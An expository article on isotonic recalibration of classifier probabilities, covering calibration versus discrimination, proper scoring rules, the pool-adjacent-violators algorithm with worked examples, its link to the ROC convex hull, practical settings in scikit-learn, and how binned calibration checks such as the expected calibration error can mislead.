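# Isotonic recalibration of predictive models: how it works, why it can fix or distort calibration, and when it improves predictions

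## Calibration, accuracy and the idea of recalibration

Isotonic recalibration is a statistical method for correcting the probabilities that a predictive model produces, such as a weather program's chance of rain or a spam filter's chance that an email is junk, without changing the model itself. It compares the model's outputs with what happened in a set of cases with known outcomes, then replaces each output with an observed frequency. A higher output never gets a lower corrected value. "Isotonic" means order-preserving, and isotonic regression means fitting a curve that never goes down.

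Whether the replacement improves the predictions depends on two properties that people often run together, calibration and discrimination.

### Calibration and discrimination

Predictions are calibrated when they agree with how often things happen. The UK Met Office, Britain's national weather service, used to explain this on its website, in a passage that Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Classifier Calibration*, a survey of the field, quote at length. An 80% chance of rain means that on about 80% of days with weather like tomorrow's, you will get rain where you are. A dry day after an 80% forecast doesn't make the forecast wrong. To find fault with it you need a long run of 80% forecasts and a count of the wet days among them. In symbols, let s be a model's output and let Y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The model is calibrated if, for every value of s,

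P(Y = 1 | output = s) = s.

Meteorologists were making this comparison over a century ago. The survey reprints a table from 1920 in which Hallenbeck sorted 123 rain forecasts into ten groups by their stated probability. Fifteen forecasts fell between 40% and 49%, and rain followed eight of them, or 53%. The forecasts in most of the other groups were also a little too low. Statisticians have many competing definitions of calibration for outcomes with many categories and for quantities such as temperature, but *Hierarchies of Calibration* (Resin, Yang and Gneiting, 2026) shows that many of them coincide when the outcome is yes or no.

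If predictions are calibrated, you can expect about 60 of 100 events with a prediction of 0.6 to occur. Höltgen (2026) builds an account of probability on this property in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, and points out that calibration gives no information about which events will occur.

Discrimination is the ability to tell cases apart, and it is separate from calibration. In a town where it rains on 30 days out of 100, Anna forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day. She is perfectly calibrated, since it rains on 30% of the days when she says 30%, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Ben looks at the sky. He forecasts 60% on 40 of the days, and it rains on 24 of them. He forecasts 10% on the other 60 days, and it rains on 6. Ben is also calibrated, and he separates wet days from dry ones. Clara sorts the days into the same two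 groups as Ben but forecasts 90% and 30%. Her discrimination is exactly as good as his, because discrimination depends only on which days get the higher forecast, but she is poorly calibrated, since it rains on only 60% and 10% of the days in those groups.

Clara's ranking is enough for some decisions, such as which 40 picnics to cancel, but many others need the probability itself. Zadrozny and Elkan, in *Obtaining calibrated probability estimates from decision trees and naive Bayesian classifiers*, give the example of a charity that spends $0.68 on each letter asking for money. A letter pays for itself if the chance of a donation times the likely amount exceeds $0.68. The chance must be above 6.8% for someone likely to give $10, and above 3.4% for someone likely to give $20. Because the cut-off differs from person to person, ranking people by their chance of donating isn't enough to decide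 whom to write to. About 5% of the people in the charity's data donated, so errors of two or three percentage points would send many letters to the wrong people.

### The Brier score and log loss

Two scores are in common use for judging probabilities against outcomes, and lower is better for both. The Brier score is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, averaged over all cases. If you forecast an 80% chance of rain and it rains, that day adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If it stays dry, the day adds (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. (Brier's own version added up the squared differences for "rain" and "no rain", which doubles every figure. Some papers still use it.)

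Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened, again averaged over cases. With natural logarithms, the 80% forecast scores −ln 0.8 = 0.22 if it rains and −ln 0.2 = 1.61 if it doesn't. The two scores diverge when extreme forecasts are wrong. A forecast of 99% followed by a dry day scores 0.98 on the Brier score, which can't go above 1, and 4.6 on log loss. A forecast of 100% followed by a dry day has infinite log loss, and one such case in a million makes the average infinite.

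Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the true probability. *Improving Multi-Class Calibration through Normalization-Aware Isotonic Techniques* (Arad and Rosset, 2025) traces the idea to Brier in 1950 and Good in 1952, who wanted a score that encouraged honest forecasts.

For the Brier score a few lines of algebra show why this works, and they also show what a Brier score is made of. Suppose the true probability of an event is p and the forecast is f. With probability p the event happens and the score is (1 − f)². With probability 1 − p it doesn't, and the score is f². The expected score is therefore

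p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p − 2pf + f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

Averaged over many cases, this gives:

expected Brier score = average of p(1 − p) + average of (f − p)².

The first term is noise, which no choice of f changes. It is 0.25 for a coin flip and zero for a certain outcome. The forecaster can reduce only the second term, the mean squared distance between the forecast f and the true probability p, which is zero when f = p.

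Suppose for now that the true chance of rain in the town is 60% on each of Ben's 40 wetter days and 10% on each of the other 60. The noise is then 0.4 × 0.24 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 0.15, and the three forecasters score as follows.

| Forecaster | Forecast on the 40 wetter days | Forecast on the 60 drier days | Noise | Mean squared distance | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 30% | 30% | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
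| Ben | 60% | 10% | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| Clara | 90% | 30% | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.66 |

Anna and Clara have the same Brier score, 0.06 worse than Ben's, but for different reasons. Anna groups together days that differ, while Clara's probabilities are miscalibrated. Someone with a record of Clara's forecasts and the weather that followed could lower her Brier score to Ben's by replacing every 90% with 60% and every 30% with 10%. Anna's forecasts can't be corrected this way because her record doesn't distinguish between the days she grouped together.

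A longer version of the same algebra makes the distinction explicit. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets it out for forecasts that take a limited number of values:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability, despite its name, measures error. It is the mean squared gap between each forecast value and the frequency of the event among the cases that got it. Resolution measures how widely those frequencies spread around the overall rate. Uncertainty is the noise you would face if you knew only the overall rate, here 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Anna scores 0 − 0 + 0.21, and Clara scores 0.06 − 0.06 + 0.21. The paper also proves that resolution equals the variance of the forecasts after recalibration, so resolution measures how useful a forecaster's sorting of cases is once the forecasts are recalibrated.

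*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) points out that noise, the "irreducible" part of a score, is irreducible only relative to the information that someone has. Suppose that Ben's 40 wetter days are a mixture, 20 days with a 90% chance of rain and 20 with a 30% chance, and that a good barometer would tell them apart. Ben is still calibrated and still scores 0.15, but the noise is now only 0.114. The other 0.036 comes from giving both kinds of day the same forecast. So a calibrated forecast can be far from the true probability of each case, as Anna's is.

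In real data we don't know the true probability p, so we can't compute the noise directly. But the noise is the same for any two sets of forecasts of the same events, so it cancels when we subtract one expected Brier score from the other. If recalibration lowers the expected Brier score by 0.01, it lowers the mean squared distance between the predictions and the true probabilities by the same amount.

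### Why a model can rank well and still be wrong

Clara is not a contrived case. Several popular kinds of model behave like her, for reasons that lie in how they work.

Naive Bayes is a simple classifier that treats every feature of a case as a separate piece of evidence. Suppose half of all emails are spam, and the word "winner" is four times as common in spam as in other mail. An email containing it has an 80% chance of being spam, or odds of 4 to 1. Now suppose the word "prize" always appears alongside "winner" and never without it. It adds no information, but naive Bayes multiplies the odds by four again, giving 16 to 1, or 94%. A third word of the same kind raises the estimate to 98%. Features in real data usually overlap in this way, so, as Zadrozny and Elkan explain, the scores pile up near 0 and 1. The cases still tend to stay in the same order, because emails with more evidence of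 spam get higher scores.

Boosted decision trees err in the other direction, with scores squeezed towards the middle. Boosting builds a long series of trees, each giving extra weight to the cases that earlier trees got wrong, and combines them in a weighted vote. A raw score is near 1 only when almost all of the vote goes one way. But boosting concentrates on the difficult cases near the boundary, and gives up some of the agreement on easy cases to get them right. *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2005) tested boosted trees on eight prediction problems after 1,024 rounds of boosting. The models were excellent at ranking, but on seven of the problems their scores never came near 0 or 1. The exception was a problem where only 3% of cases were positive. On the one problem followed round by round, more boosting pushed the scores further towards the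 middle.

*Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2005) found that neural networks and bagged trees (which average many trees grown separately) had neither bias and were well calibrated. But the much larger neural networks of the following decade tended to be overconfident, and *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) revived interest in correcting them.

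### Recalibration

To recalibrate a model, you collect its raw scores on cases with known outcomes and learn a function g that turns a raw score into a probability. For each new case, the model computes its score s and you report g(s). The model stays unchanged, and you don't need to know how it works.

The cases used to learn g are called the calibration set, and they should not include cases the model was trained on. A model's scores match the outcomes better on its training cases than on new ones, because it was fitted to those outcomes. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana point out that boosted trees are often flexible enough to score every negative training case below every positive one. An isotonic fit to those scores returns a function that takes only the values 0 and 1, so it would give every new case a probability of 0 or 1.

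Holding back labelled data for calibration leaves less for training, but cross-validation avoids this loss. You split the data into three parts, train on two and score the third, and repeat until every case has a score from a model that wasn't trained on it. The pooled scores then serve as the calibration set. A separate set matters less for simple models. Zadrozny and Elkan judged it unnecessary for naive Bayes and used all of their training data for both training and calibration.

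That leaves the choice of g. The best-known alternative to the isotonic method is Platt scaling, which Platt (1999) devised for support vector machines. These are classifiers whose raw output is a signed distance from a boundary, which isn't a probability at all. Platt scaling assumes that g is an S-shaped curve with two parameters:

g(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(As + B)).

A sets how steep the curve is and B shifts it sideways. With A = −2 and B = 0, a score of 0 becomes 50%, a score of 1 becomes 88% and a score of 2 becomes 98%. You choose A and B to minimise log loss on the calibration set. To guard against overfitting, Platt moved the outcomes slightly away from 0 and 1. With eight positive cases in the calibration set, for example, each counts as 0.9 instead of 1.

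An S-curve suits boosted trees and support vector machines well because it stretches scores away from the middle, but it fits poorly when scores are already too extreme. Silva Filho and colleagues tried it on an artificial overconfident classifier, where it helped little, and on a small neural network, where it made calibration worse for some ranges of scores. They warn that fitting this curve to probabilities that are already calibrated will make them miscalibrated. Converting the probabilities to log-odds first removes part of this problem, because the curve with A = −1 and B = 0 then leaves them unchanged.

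Isotonic recalibration drops the S-curve and requires only that g never decreases. Among all such functions, it picks the one with the smallest sum of squared differences between g(s) and the outcomes, and therefore the lowest Brier score, on the calibration set. The result is a step function. The pool-adjacent-violators (PAV) algorithm finds it by merging neighbouring groups of cases whenever the average outcome falls as the score rises. The method uses the model's scores only to rank the cases and takes the recalibrated values from the outcomes.

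Because an isotonic fit can have many steps, it can fit chance patterns in the calibration set that a two-parameter curve would miss, particularly when the set is small. Each flat step also gives one probability to cases that the model had scored differently, which may reduce the model's discrimination. If the ranking itself is wrong, so that cases scoring 0.7 come true less often than cases scoring 0.6, the isotonic fit can only give both groups the same probability, not reverse their order.

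### Origins

Isotonic regression is much older than its use on classifiers, and several people developed it separately. *Isotone Optimization in R* (de Leeuw, Hornik and Mair, 2009) recounts the history. Constance van Eeden defended a dissertation on estimating ordered parameters in Amsterdam in June 1958, drawing on four articles she had published in the previous two years. At the ceremony her supervisor, Van Dantzig, remarked that an American professor had published a paper on the same problem just before she finished. He meant Brunk, whose 1955 paper appeared in the same journal and year as a paper by Ayer, Brunk and three others that is now the usual citation for the PAV algorithm. Miles and Bartholomew published further versions in 1959.

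Machine learning researchers came to isotonic recalibration through a cruder method. To correct naive Bayes scores, Zadrozny and Elkan had sorted the training cases by score, divided them into ten bins of equal size, and assigned each new case the frequency of positive cases in its bin. The user chose the number of bins and so, in effect, their boundaries. *Transforming classifier scores into accurate multiclass probability estimates* (2002), by the same researchers, instead used isotonic regression, which sets the boundaries from the data. They tested it on naive Bayes and support vector machines, and it applies to any classifier that can rank cases.

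## How the isotonic map is computed

Isotonic regression sets its bin boundaries by solving a minimisation problem. Sort the n cases in the calibration set by raw score, so that s₁ < s₂ < … < sₙ, and call their outcomes y₁, …, yₙ. Each case also has a positive weight wᵢ, which is 1 unless you choose otherwise. The task is to find a fitted value gᵢ for each case that will

minimise w₁(y₁ − g₁)² + w₂(y₂ − g₂)² + … + wₙ(yₙ − gₙ)², subject to g₁ ≤ g₂ ≤ … ≤ gₙ.

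Without the ordering condition, the best choice would be gᵢ = yᵢ for every case, which fits perfectly but doesn't help predict new cases. Adding the condition still leaves exactly one best set of values. The raw scores are used only to sort the cases, so if they all lie between 0 and 1, squaring them would leave the fitted values unchanged.

### The PAV algorithm, step by step

Suppose ten cases have raw scores 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 and so on up to 0.95, and outcomes 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. The PAV algorithm starts by putting each case in its own block, with its outcome as the block's value. It then merges two neighbouring blocks where the left value is higher than the right one, gives the merged block the average of its outcomes, and repeats this until no such pair remains.

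The algorithm works up from the lowest score. The first pair out of order is cases 3 and 4, with values 1 and 0, which merge at 1/2. Case 5 has the value 0, which is below 1/2, so it joins the block and lowers the block's value to 1/3. The next pair out of order is cases 6 and 7, which merge at 1/2. That is above 1/3 and below 1, so the algorithm stops.

| Case | Raw score | Outcome | After merging 3 and 4 | After adding 5 | After merging 6 and 7 |
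|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 6 | 0.55 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 7 | 0.65 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 8 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.85 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The result has four blocks, with values 0 (two cases), 1/3 (three), 1/2 (two) and 1 (three).

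Cases 1 and 2 have equal values, so merging them is optional. *Optimal solutions to the isotonic regression problem* (2019) distinguishes such merges from necessary and invalid ones. Optional merges don't change the result when you fit averages, but they matter when you fit medians, because a block can then have a range of equally good values.

A merge can also lower a block's mean below that of the block before it, so those two blocks must merge as well. Busing (2022), in *Monotone Regression*, works through the values 8, 4, 8, 2, 2, 0, 8. The first two values merge into a block with mean 6, and the next two into a block with mean 5. Since 5 is below 6, the two blocks merge at 5.5. Adding the next 2 lowers the mean to 4.8, and adding the 0 lowers it to 4. The final fit is six 4s and an 8. As the example shows, the outcomes don't have to be 0 or 1.

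You can make the merges in any order and get the same result, because the problem has only one solution (Fawcett and Niculescu-Mizil, 2007, *PAV and the ROC convex hull*).

### Why the merges are right

Suppose a block has k cases of equal weight, m of them positive, and all must share the value c. Their squared error is

m(1 − c)² + (k − m)c² = k(c − m/k)² + a term that doesn't depend on c.

This is smallest when c = m/k, the average outcome. With unequal weights the same algebra gives the weighted average.

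Cases 3, 4 and 5 share a value because of the order condition. Without it, the best value would be 1/2 for cases 3 and 4 and 0 for case 5, but the condition doesn't allow case 5 a lower value than the cases before it. Suppose we give cases 3 and 4 the value 0.2 and case 5 the value 0.4, which the condition allows. Raising the 0.2 toward 1/2 or lowering the 0.4 toward 0 would reduce the error. At least one of these moves is possible whenever there is a gap between the two values, so the best solution has no gap.

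The same reasoning gives a test for a finished block. Brümmer and du Preez (2013), in *The PAV algorithm optimizes binary proper scoring rules*, prove that wherever you cut a block in two, the left part's average is at least as high as the whole block's, and the right part's is no higher. The block 1, 0, 0 averages 1/3. Cutting it after the first case gives parts that average 1 and 0, and cutting it after the second gives 1/2 and 0. Splitting the block would help only if each part could take its own average, but both pairs decrease, which an isotonic map doesn't allow.

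### The min-max formula

You can also write each fitted value directly, without merging anything. In 1955 Ayer, Brunk and their co-authors proved that

gᵢ = the maximum over a ≤ i of the minimum over b ≥ i of the average of yₐ, …, y_b.

The fitted value for case i depends on the averages of all runs of consecutive cases that include i. Each possible starting case a has a lowest average among the runs that start there, and the fitted value is the highest of these lowest averages. Taking the highest average for each end point and then the lowest of those gives the same answer.

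For case 4 in the example, a run can start at case 1, 2, 3 or 4. The lowest average is 1/5 for runs that start at case 1, 1/4 for those that start at case 2 and 1/3 for those that start at case 3, each reached by stopping at case 5. For runs that start at case 4 the lowest is 0, the average of case 4 alone. The highest of these four values is 1/3, as before.

The formula is useful in proofs because it gives the answer in one line, but it is slow to compute. For case 4 alone, it involves 28 averages.

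### One map for every proper score

Isotonic regression minimises squared error, whereas Platt scaling minimises log loss. An isotonic fit that minimises log loss gives the same map as one that minimises squared error. Brümmer and du Preez proved that the PAV solution is the best non-decreasing fit under every proper scoring rule that meets mild technical conditions.

Their proof treats a scoring rule as a mixture of the costs of yes-or-no decisions. Suppose you act whenever the predicted probability q is above a threshold t, and that a miss costs 1/t and a false alarm costs 1/(1 − t). Now average these costs over all thresholds, using weights ρ(t) that add up to 1. The loss is then

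- ∫ ρ(t)/t dt, from q to 1, if the event happens, and
- ∫ ρ(t)/(1 − t) dt, from 0 to q, if it doesn't.

With equal weight on every threshold, the first integral is −ln q and the rule is log loss. With ρ(t) = 6t(1 − t), the rule is three times the Brier score. With all the weight on one threshold, the rule is the loss from one particular decision.

Take a group of cases in which the event happens with frequency r, and change their shared probability from q to q′. The average loss changes by

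∫ (t − r) ρ(t) / (t(1 − t)) dt, from q to q′.

Everything in this integral except (t − r) is positive or zero, so moving the shared probability towards r from either side never increases the loss, whatever the weights. The argument for merging cases 3, 4 and 5 used only this fact, so the same merges are right under all of these rules.

The 1955 proof covered log loss, and later proofs covered every convex scoring rule. The loss from a single decision isn't convex, because it jumps at the threshold, so those proofs don't cover it. Fawcett and Niculescu-Mizil stated the result for any proper scoring rule without proving it, and when Brümmer and du Preez asked, they replied that they had assumed proper scoring rules were convex. For outcomes that aren't 0 or 1, such as the size of an insurance claim, Wüthrich and Ziegel (2023), in *Isotonic Recalibration under a Low Signal-to-Noise Ratio*, cite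 a similar theorem that the map is the same for every Bregman loss, meaning the losses for which the mean is the best forecast.

If a false alarm costs $2 and a miss costs $3 in the example, acting pays when the probability is above 40%. Cases 6 to 10 have fitted values above 40%, and acting on them produces one false alarm (case 7) and one miss (case 3), for a total of $5. This is the lowest total among the eleven possible cut-offs, counting "always act" and "never act". The next lowest is $6, with the cut-off just below case 3 or just below case 8.

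All of this applies to the cases used for the fit. For this reason, *Likelihood-ratio calibration using prior-weighted proper scoring rules* (2013), a study of systems that recognise speakers by voice, uses PAV as a benchmark. It fits the map to the test's true answers to find the best score that any order-preserving correction could have reached on that test. According to the paper, a PAV map fitted to separate development data would not be optimal on the test. Brümmer and du Preez use PAV in the same way, but correct their own speaker-recognition systems with a smooth parametric curve.

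### The convex hull of the ROC curve

The ROC curve is a standard plot of discrimination. To draw it, you lower the cut-off from the highest score to the lowest, and at each point plot the share of positive cases above the cut-off (the hit rate) against the share of negative cases above it (the false-alarm rate). The better the ranking, the closer the curve comes to the top left corner. The area under the curve is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, counting ties as half.

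The ten cases include five positives and five negatives. The three highest scores are all positive, so the curve rises straight to a hit rate of 0.6. Case 7 then moves it right, case 6 moves it up, cases 5 and 4 move it right, and so on, which leaves dents in the curve. Stretch a string over the top of it and you get the convex hull, with corners at these points:

(0, 0), (0, 0.6), (0.2, 0.8), (0.6, 1) and (1, 1).

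The string has four straight segments, and they cover the same cases as the four PAV blocks. Fawcett and Niculescu-Mizil proved that this always happens, because two neighbouring groups form a dent in the curve exactly when their averages are out of order. You can even read the fitted values off the slopes:

fitted value = slope × skew / (1 + slope × skew),

where skew is the ratio of positive to negative cases, here 1. The segment from (0, 0.6) to (0.2, 0.8) has slope 1, which gives 1/2. The next has slope 1/2, which gives 1/3. The vertical first segment corresponds to a value of 1 and the flat last one to 0.

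The hull also shows why merging does no harm on the fitting cases. A cut-off between cases 6 and 7 lies in a dent. It has one more false alarm than a cut-off just above case 7 and no more hits, so it is never the best choice, however false alarms and misses are weighted. Merging the two cases removes that cut-off. Removing both dents raises the area under the curve from 0.84 to 0.90 on these ten cases.

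Berta, Bach and Jordan (2023), in *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression*, get the same result from a graph. It plots the number of positives so far against the number of cases so far, going from the lowest score to the highest. The slopes of a string pulled tight underneath the points are the fitted values. In the example, the string runs through (0, 0), (2, 0), (5, 1), (7, 2) and (10, 5), and its slopes are 0, 1/3, 1/2 and 1.

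### Running time

Sorting the n cases is the slowest step and takes time proportional to n log n. PAV then takes time proportional to n, because it makes at most n − 1 merges. Each merge reduces the number of blocks by one.

Busing describes two programming mistakes that lose this advantage. The first is to write the new average into every case of a block after each merge. A large block then gets rewritten many times, and the total time can grow with n². It is better to store only each block's average, weight and last case, and fill in the individual values at the end. The second mistake is to fix one violation at a time and then start again from the beginning. On Busing's example of seven numbers, this takes ten steps, compared with seven when the program looks back after each merge and five for Busing's own program, which also looks ahead.

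### Choices left to the user

The isotonic fit has no settings to tune, which van der Laan and van der Laan (2026) list among its advantages in *"Calibeating" Prediction-Powered Inference*. They use the fit to correct a model's predictions before combining them with a small set of measured outcomes to estimate a population average. But the minimisation problem doesn't determine everything you need in practice.

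The problem above assumes that all raw scores differ, but many models give several cases the same score. de Leeuw and colleagues describe three ways to handle these ties. The primary approach lets tied cases have different fitted values, the secondary approach requires their fitted values to be equal, and the tertiary approach requires only that the average fitted value of each tied group not decrease as the score increases.

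The secondary approach is the right one for recalibration, because a new case with a tied score needs one probability. Suppose cases 2 and 3, with outcomes 0 and 1, both scored 0.20. The primary approach would give them 0 and 1/3, leaving no single probability for a new case that scores 0.20. The secondary approach replaces both outcomes with their average, 1/2, and then runs PAV. The two cases join cases 4 and 5 in a block of four with the value 1/4. If a program ignores ties, its results depend on the order of the tied cases in the file. The Python library scikit-learn uses the secondary approach, according to its *IsotonicRegression* documentation.

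When cases have weights, each block's value is a weighted average. If case 3 counted double, its block's value would rise from 1/3 to 1/2 and equal the next block's value. Insurers weight each policy by its exposure, so a policy in force for six months counts half as much as one in force for a year. Twelve of the fifteen programs that Busing compared accept weights.

Weights can also correct for a calibration set with the wrong mix of positive and negative cases. Half of the ten cases are positive. Suppose that only 10% will be positive in real use, but that scores within each class will be distributed as before. You can then give each positive case a ninth of the weight of a negative one. The block at 1/3 falls to 1/19, or about 5%, and the block at 1/2 falls to 10%. Brümmer and du Preez show that reweighting the two classes shifts the log-odds of every possible block by the same amount,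 so the boundaries stay where they are and you don't need to run the algorithm again.

**New scores between the fitted ones.** The solution gives values only at the ten fitted scores. A new case with a score of 0.72 falls between case 7, fitted at 0.5, and case 8, fitted at 1, and any value from 0.5 to 1 would preserve the order. A step function gives 0.5 or 1, depending on where you put the step. Wüthrich and Ziegel use the midpoint, 0.75, for predictions, and a step function to see which cases the map groups together. scikit-learn draws a straight line between the two fitted points, which gives 0.85. Its *Probability calibration* guide describes the isotonic fit as a step function, but scikit-learn's predictions for new cases follow a piecewise linear curve, and some of them don't equal any block's average. With thousands of calibration cases, the gaps are usually narrow and the choice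 matters little.

A new case could fall outside the fitted range, for example by scoring 0.97, above every score in the calibration set. By default, scikit-learn's isotonic regression returns NaN for such a score. You can set it to use the fitted value at the nearest end of the range instead, which here is 1, or to raise an error.

Whenever the lowest-scoring case is negative and the highest-scoring one is positive, the map starts at 0 and ends at 1. In the example, a new case with a score of 0.8 gets a probability of 100% based on three cases. Berta and colleagues note that a single wrong prediction of 0% or 100% makes log loss infinite. The simplest protection is to limit the fitted values to a range such as 0.01 to 0.99, which scikit-learn allows.

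### What the map cannot do

An isotonic map can undo any distortion that preserves the order of the cases, but it never reverses the model's order, which is why cases 6 and 7 both ended up at 1/2. Wüthrich and Ziegel therefore say the method is informative only if the model ranks cases correctly by their true chances.

This order guarantee applies to a single model with a single map. By default, scikit-learn's calibration tool trains several copies of the model on different parts of the data, fits a map to each, and averages the results. The average can rank two cases differently from an individual copy.

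The map also creates ties. The ten cases had ten different scores and now have only four values. If the true chances for cases 3, 4 and 5 were 25%, 35% and 45%, as the model had predicted, the map has discarded correct information by giving them all 1/3. Noisier outcomes generally lead to more merging. Wüthrich and Ziegel simulated 100 cases whose outcomes were a rising trend plus random noise. The fit had 46 blocks, but only 13 when they made the same noise ten times larger. Brümmer and du Preez point out that you can keep the original ranking by adding a tiny upward slope to each flat stretch, which barely worsens the score.

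The third limit is that the map can't follow a true curve that falls. Suppose a bank's fraud model gives its highest scores to large, unusual payments, many of which are deposits on houses. Among 100 payments at each score, 20 were fraudulent at 0.3, 60 at 0.6 and only 40 at 0.9. The isotonic map returns 20%, 50% and 50%. Using the fraud rate in each of three bins would give the right answers, but the isotonic map would still return 50% for both upper groups even with a million payments in each.

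If higher scores always mean a lower chance of the outcome, PAV merges all cases into one block and gives each the overall frequency. scikit-learn has an option that checks whether outcomes tend to rise or fall with the score and fits a falling map if they fall.

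## How calibration is checked, and how the checks mislead

Before recalibrating a model you need to know whether its probabilities are wrong, and afterwards whether they have improved. If a model is calibrated, the event happens in 37% of the cases with a forecast of 37%, and likewise for every other forecast. This is hard to test directly because many models give nearly every case a different probability, so there may be only one case at 37%. People therefore use cruder comparisons, and a bad forecast can pass most of them.

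### Calibration-in-the-large

The simplest check compares two averages. Forecasts f₁, …, fₙ with outcomes y₁, …, yₙ are calibrated in the large if

(f₁ + … + fₙ) / n = (y₁ + … + yₙ) / n.

Medical researchers often report the ratio of the observed number of events to the number the model predicted. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, calculate this ratio for ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In a test on 894 women, 434 had malignant tumours and the ratio was 1.23, so the model's probabilities added up to only about 353.

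An overall error in predicted risk matters when people act on a cut-off. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a test of two models of the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease on 2 million British patients. The models ranked patients almost equally well, with areas under the ROC curve of 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham, but NICE Framingham overestimated the risk. If treatment started at a risk of 20%, NICE Framingham would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while the well-calibrated QRISK2 would select 110.

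Calibration-in-the-large detects forecasts that are too high or too low on average, but errors in opposite directions cancel. In the town where it rains on 60% of the 40 wetter days and 10% of the 60 drier ones, a fourth forecaster, Dora, forecasts 72% on the wetter days and 2% on the drier ones. Her average forecast is 30%, which matches the share of days with rain, so she passes. Yet she expects 4.8 too many rainy days in the first group and 4.8 too few in the second. Someone who forecast 0% on the wetter days and 50% on the drier ones would also pass.

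### Calibration-by-bin and the expected calibration error

To stop opposite errors cancelling, you can compare the averages within groups of similar forecasts. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into K bins. Let bin k hold nₖ cases with average forecast f̄ₖ and outcome frequency ȳₖ. The forecasts are calibrated by bin if f̄ₖ = ȳₖ in every bin. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of cases:

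ECE = (n₁/n) |ȳ₁ − f̄₁| + … + (n_K/n) |ȳ_K − f̄_K|.

Here are the ten cases used earlier to illustrate the PAV algorithm, with scores from 0.05 to 0.95, sorted into five bins.

| Bin | Cases | Average forecast | Outcome frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 2 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 2 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
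| 0.8 to 1 | 2 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.10 |

The ECE is 0.12. A reliability diagram plots the outcome frequencies against the average forecasts, and calibrated forecasts should lie near its diagonal.

The same ten forecasts have an ECE of 0 with one bin, 0.05 with two equal-width bins, and 0.33 with ten. With one bin, the check reduces to calibration-in-the-large.

Wide bins make the ECE too low because errors within a bin can cancel. In the middle bin of the table, a forecast of 0.45 was followed by a 0 and a forecast of 0.55 by a 1, but the average forecast equals the average outcome. The ECE is meant to estimate the average of |P(Y = 1 | f) − f| over all forecasts f. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out that binning can conceal opposite errors within a bin and that sampling adds a separate error.

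Narrow bins make the ECE too high because of sampling error. If a bin contains a single case with a forecast of 50%, the gap is 0.5 whatever the outcome. If it contains 20 cases that each have a true chance of 30%, the outcome frequency will typically miss 30% by about ten percentage points, and it takes 2,000 cases to bring that down to one point. Chance gaps go both ways, but the ECE counts them all as positive, so they don't cancel. *V-ECE* (2026) explains that the ECE measures the distance to a histogram on the same data used to build it, so noise inflates the ECE even for a perfectly calibrated model.

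You can work out the size of this effect in a simple case. Suppose the forecasts are perfectly calibrated and spread evenly between 0 and 1, and you average the squared gaps instead of the absolute ones. A formula in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) implies that the expected result is close to K/(6n) for K bins and n cases, although the true answer is 0. With 15 bins and 200 cases that is 0.0125, or a typical gap of 11 percentage points. The expected result doubles if you double the number of bins and halves if you double the number of cases.

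Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, found the same problem with more realistic scores. They simulated a perfectly calibrated model whose scores were distributed like those of a real image classifier, again with 200 cases and 15 bins. Across a million simulated data sets, the ECE was systematically large. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, so the ECE can rank a better-calibrated model below a worse one. *Random Forest Calibration* (2025) cites an experiment by Gruber and Buettner in which, with little data, a perfectly calibrated model had a higher measured calibration error than a mediocre one.

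The ECE can lead people to choose the wrong recalibration method. Roelofs and colleagues compared three methods on ten image classifiers: histogram binning, which replaces each score with the outcome frequency in its bin; isotonic regression; and temperature scaling, which has one parameter. Choosing by the usual ECE gave the best method for three of the ten classifiers. Choosing by their alternative measure, which puts equal numbers of cases in each bin and adds bins for as long as the outcome frequencies rise from bin to bin, gave the best method for seven. They estimated which method was best from smooth curves fitted to the data, because a real classifier's true probabilities are unknown.

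Moving the bin edges can also change the ECE, even when the number of cases is large. Language models often state their confidence as 90, 95 or 100 out of 100, so a small shift in an edge can move a large share of the answers to another bin. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) measured the ECE of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and found that the results with 10 and 20 bins differed by up to about 13% in relative terms. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues complain that the choice of bins "enables the analyst to fudge results", on purpose or by accident (quoted in Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, 2023).

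The ECE also ignores discrimination, and better bins wouldn't fix that. Anna forecasts 30% every day, and the event happens on 30% of days, so her ECE is 0 however you draw the bins.

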